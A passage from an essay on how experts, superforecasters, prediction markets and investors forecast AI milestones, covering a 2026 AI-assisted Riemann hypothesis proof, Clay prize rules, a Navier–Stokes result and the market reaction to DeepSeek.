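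*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) explains how the chains lead to the result. They help show that a certain sum over the primes stays below a limit throughout stretches arbitrarily far along the number line. Any zero to the right of the critical line would conflict with that limit. The zeta function's symmetry means a zero to the left would have a partner to the right, so every zero must be on the line. The argument therefore rules out every exception, which a bound on the share of zeros cannot do.

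Both results use a classical formula that links zeros to primes, but so does much of the research on the zeta function. Alpöge's timeline starts on 6 October, almost two months after the August paper, with a result on Stepanov's method that OpenAI had announced. Maynard therefore appears to have been right about the method. A connection could still be found, because nobody has written out the whole argument in a form people can follow. Rubinstein's 265-page guide relies on 13 statements it does not prove, and Holtz's shorter account in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026) leaves out the central estimate about primes.

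Being right about the method did not help anyone predict the date. The August and November results had Claude in common, along with Alpöge, who had helped to check the first and guided the work on the second. "No closer to being solved" was a fair description of the mathematics but would have badly misled a reader who took it as a forecast. In the same article, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave a better clue when he said he saw further evidence that AI could do interesting research, as opposed to solving specific problems that people gave it. Anthropic also kept the two judgements separate, expressing doubts about the techniques while remarking that Claude, "like many of us", might underestimate the rate of AI progress.

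Even someone who interpreted the August result perfectly would probably not have expected a proof in November. If they had given it a 2% chance in July and thought the August result was three times as likely if a proof was coming as if it wasn't, their estimate would have risen to just under 6%. The mistake was to leave the estimate at 2% because the method led nowhere.

### What forecasters had expected

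In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven Millennium Prize Problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Before the recent AI results, mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially help solve one. They answered between 18 August and 15 September 2025, soon after AI systems reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

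Other forecasts were about the Riemann hypothesis itself. In late 2025, the Metaculus page for isinlor's (2020) question, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, also showed the site's median date for a solution, December 2059. The later Metaculus dates in the table come from *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and may be for a slightly different question. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports the forecasts by the mathematician Terence Tao and by superforecasters in a later LEAP survey.

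| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2025 | AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium problem by 2030 | 20.4% |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2025 | The same | 20.5% |
| Metaculus, late 2025 | Solution of the Riemann hypothesis | 2059 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The same | 2040s |
| Metaculus, just before the proof | The same | 2035 |
| Terence Tao, 2026 | AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 2050 |
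| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | Solution of another Millennium problem by the end of 2026 | 10% |

The Metaculus forecast had moved more than 20 years earlier in about 12 months but was still nine years too late. What users believed may have been somewhat more accurate than the published date. Only 21 people had contributed to the 2059 forecast, and Mowshowitz points out that many users leave old predictions in place, so the median lags behind what they would predict if asked again.

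Small prediction markets offered little help. In October 2025, traders using play money on *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* gave an 86% chance that nobody would have a proof by then. That price is almost meaningless as a forecast, because the rules cancelled the market if no proof appeared, so traders who correctly bet on that outcome would win nothing.

Claude did no better than the people. Asked how likely an effort like Alpöge's was to succeed within 40 days, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Mowshowitz thinks its biggest mistake was to overlook what the question implied. People seldom ask about such a specific event unless something has happened, and here the proof already existed.

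In March 2026 Tao had given a reason to expect a long wait. He said mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis because they are fairly sure a solution will require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. In Armstrong and Sotala's terms, the problem needed insight. Alpöge's account suggests the proof did need such a connection, since it links areas that few mathematicians have mastered together. But Tao seems to have been wrong about how soon AI could help supply the insight.

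### How one superforecaster reached 40%

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, gave AI a 40% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2030, about twice the panel's median. He gave it an 80% chance by 2040, compared with the median of 60% that Murphy and colleagues report among experts. He explained his reasoning in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

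Mayland began with how often mathematicians solve such problems. They had solved one in the 25 years since the prize began, but he thought this rate overstated the chance of another solution in the next 25, because the problems are about a century old on average. His estimate from history alone was therefore low.

Mayland was unsure how much to infer from AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks. The hardest FrontierMath questions seemed to him closer to a Millennium problem than olympiad questions did, but still far from one. With Moravec's paradox in mind, he also tried not to assume that a problem must be hard for AI because it is extremely hard for people.

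A remark by Hassabis influenced Mayland's forecast the most. At the beginning of 2025, Hassabis said that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. Later press reports suggested that it was the Navier–Stokes problem. Mayland had to decide whether Hassabis was exaggerating, and described this part of the job as being "a bullshit filter". He was surprised that the other panellists had not given the remark more weight, though some of them may never have heard it.

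Finally, Mayland imagined that his forecast had failed and asked why. He might have believed too much hype or overestimated how hard the problems were for AI. He thought the second was more likely, because DeepMind was already using its systems on the problem and they would only improve.

In the same interview, Mayland predicted that driverless cars would provide 2.2% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, compared with the experts' median of 7.3%. His forecast about mathematics therefore did not simply reflect optimism about AI. He expected regulation and manufacturing to slow the spread of cars that already worked, whereas an AI system faced no similar obstacles to producing a proof.

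Mayland relied less on interpreting published results than on deciding whose private knowledge to trust. This worked here, but Musk's forecast and Amodei's forecast about code were too early, so anyone who believed every confident executive would have a mixed record. Hassabis's statement was unusually easy to assess because he named a type of problem and a date, and his own team was working on it.

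### Navier–Stokes and the two-year rule

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the prize problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down. The press had linked Hassabis's remark to this problem. OpenAI, a rival of his company, announced a solution in September 2026, a few months after the date he had suggested. On 20 November, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result.

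The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called OpenAI's solution a milestone in the history of mathematics. The society stressed that the solution closely followed a strategy suggested by Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, and that mathematicians had worked on it with AI models. But the society found the speed remarkable. Here too, people could reach one conclusion about the method and another about AI's abilities. The proof was less original because mathematicians already knew the strategy, but an AI system that can quickly finish what specialists have started is a good reason to expect more proofs.

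Mayland noticed that, for LEAP's question, a problem would count as solved only once the Clay institute had recognised the solution, so the Riemann and Navier–Stokes proofs do not settle the question on their own. Clay requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. This process took seven years for the Poincaré conjecture.

The rule made an award by the end of 2027 almost impossible, because someone would have had to publish a solution by the end of 2025. Mayland therefore put the chance at 2%. Although the proofs came in 2026, he will probably still earn a nearly perfect score of 0.0004. Someone who foresaw both proofs but ignored the rule and answered 95% would score 0.90, close to the worst possible.

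The 2030 forecasts could go either way.

| By the end of 2030 | Squared error for the experts' 20.4% | Squared error for Mayland's 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Clay recognises a solution | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Clay has not yet done so | 0.04 | 0.16 |

Which forecast looks better may depend on how fast journals and committees work. A seven-year wait from November 2026 would end in late 2033. The Riemann proof may take especially long, because Alpöge released computer code without a conventional paper. Maynard is confident that the proof is correct, but according to IT之家's *菲尔兹奖得主梅纳德谈“AI攻克黎曼猜想”* (2026), he thinks mathematicians may fully accept it only when someone truly understands it and can explain it to others. McBurnett reports that Kevin Buzzard, another mathematician, said "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

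LEAP's question also requires five specialists to agree that AI's contribution was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". Alpöge's statement that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" supports this for the Riemann proof. However, Alessandro Maria Masullo has drafted a different proof of more than 900 pages without AI. Masullo says it is far from ready and has many problems, but if it eventually works, some specialists might conclude that mathematicians could have found a proof without Claude.

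Mayland suggested that these details might explain why other forecasters had given such low probabilities. If so, we can infer little from the median of 20% about what the panel expected AI to achieve. An expert who thought AI had a 50% chance of producing a proof in time, and that Clay had a 40% chance of recognising it by the deadline, would also have answered 20%. Clay's rules are sensible for awarding $1 million, but they make it hard to tell whether forecasters understood AI.

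### How people changed their forecasts after the proof

Traders on real-money prediction markets responded to the Riemann proof by raising the probability that P versus NP would be solved before 2028 from 5% to more than 50% in about a week. P versus NP, another Millennium problem, is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Mowshowitz called the rise an overreaction, though he also thought 5% had been too low.

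Going from 5% to 50% implies a likelihood ratio of 19, which is high but not absurd, given that most forecasters had thought the Riemann proof unlikely. A trader who had expected the proof by late 2026 would have had much less reason to raise their estimate. Mowshowitz had a stronger objection to the market's 16% chance of a verified solution in the 37 days left in the year.

Yudkowsky drew the much broader conclusion that similar methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. He called the Riemann hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. Being named in advance does give it an advantage as evidence, because nobody chose it for having turned out to be easy for AI. With earlier results, a sceptic could reasonably suspect that AI companies were publicising whichever famous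 problems AI had found easy.

But Williams suggests that the abilities needed for such a proof may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Mathematicians' opinions can't show which view is right, because the dispute is about how success in mathematics relates to everything else AI might do. Better evidence would be whether the same models also become much more useful for work that can't be checked automatically.

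### DeepSeek and Nvidia's fall

In the mathematical cases, specialists and outsiders mostly responded to the same news at the same time. With DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, investors reacted a month after specialists had begun discussing the main evidence. In late December 2024, DeepSeek published a technical report on its V3 model, whose weights anyone could download. DeepSeek put the cost of training at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It stated in the report that this covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments.

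Andrej Karpathy noticed the report at once and wrote that DeepSeek had matched leading models on a tiny budget. He concluded that companies still needed large clusters of chips but should waste less of what they had.

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 that could reason at length before answering. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. Over the following week, DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, and the company lost almost $600 billion in market value, at the time the largest one-day loss of any company in American history.

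Many investors seem to have reasoned that if a leading model could be trained for $6 million, AI companies would need far fewer of Nvidia's chips. But that figure covered only DeepSeek's final training run, so it was not comparable with American companies' total spending on chips and data centres, which also paid for research, failed experiments and serving customers. Even a real fall in costs does not necessarily reduce demand for chips. If the cost of training a given model falls to a quarter and companies do more than four times as much training, they will spend more than before.

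In an essay that week, Dario Amodei argued that V3 was the more important advance and should have attracted attention a month earlier. He thought its cost was roughly in line with the steady fall in the price of a given level of performance, and that companies would use the savings to train better models. Amodei ran a competitor and was calling for tighter limits on chip exports to China, so he had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement. But his explanation matched Karpathy's reaction from December, before the market fell.

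Demand for Nvidia's chips kept growing, so the idea that cheaper models would soon reduce it was wrong, at least through October 2025. The company's data-centre revenue rose from $35.6 billion in the three months to January 2025 to $51.2 billion in the three months to October. By July the company was worth $4 trillion, more than before its shares fell.

The fall may have been rational even though the price recovered. A share price averages over many possible futures, and a one-in-three chance that Nvidia would lose half its value would justify a drop of about 17%. R1 was also new evidence, since V3 alone had not shown that DeepSeek could match OpenAI's reasoning models. Investors' delay is harder to defend, because the cost figure that alarmed them had been public for a month, along with DeepSeek's warning about what it left out. An investor who had asked Karpathy about V3 in December would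 have learned of the breakthrough weeks before the market reacted, and why it was no reason to expect companies to stop buying chips.
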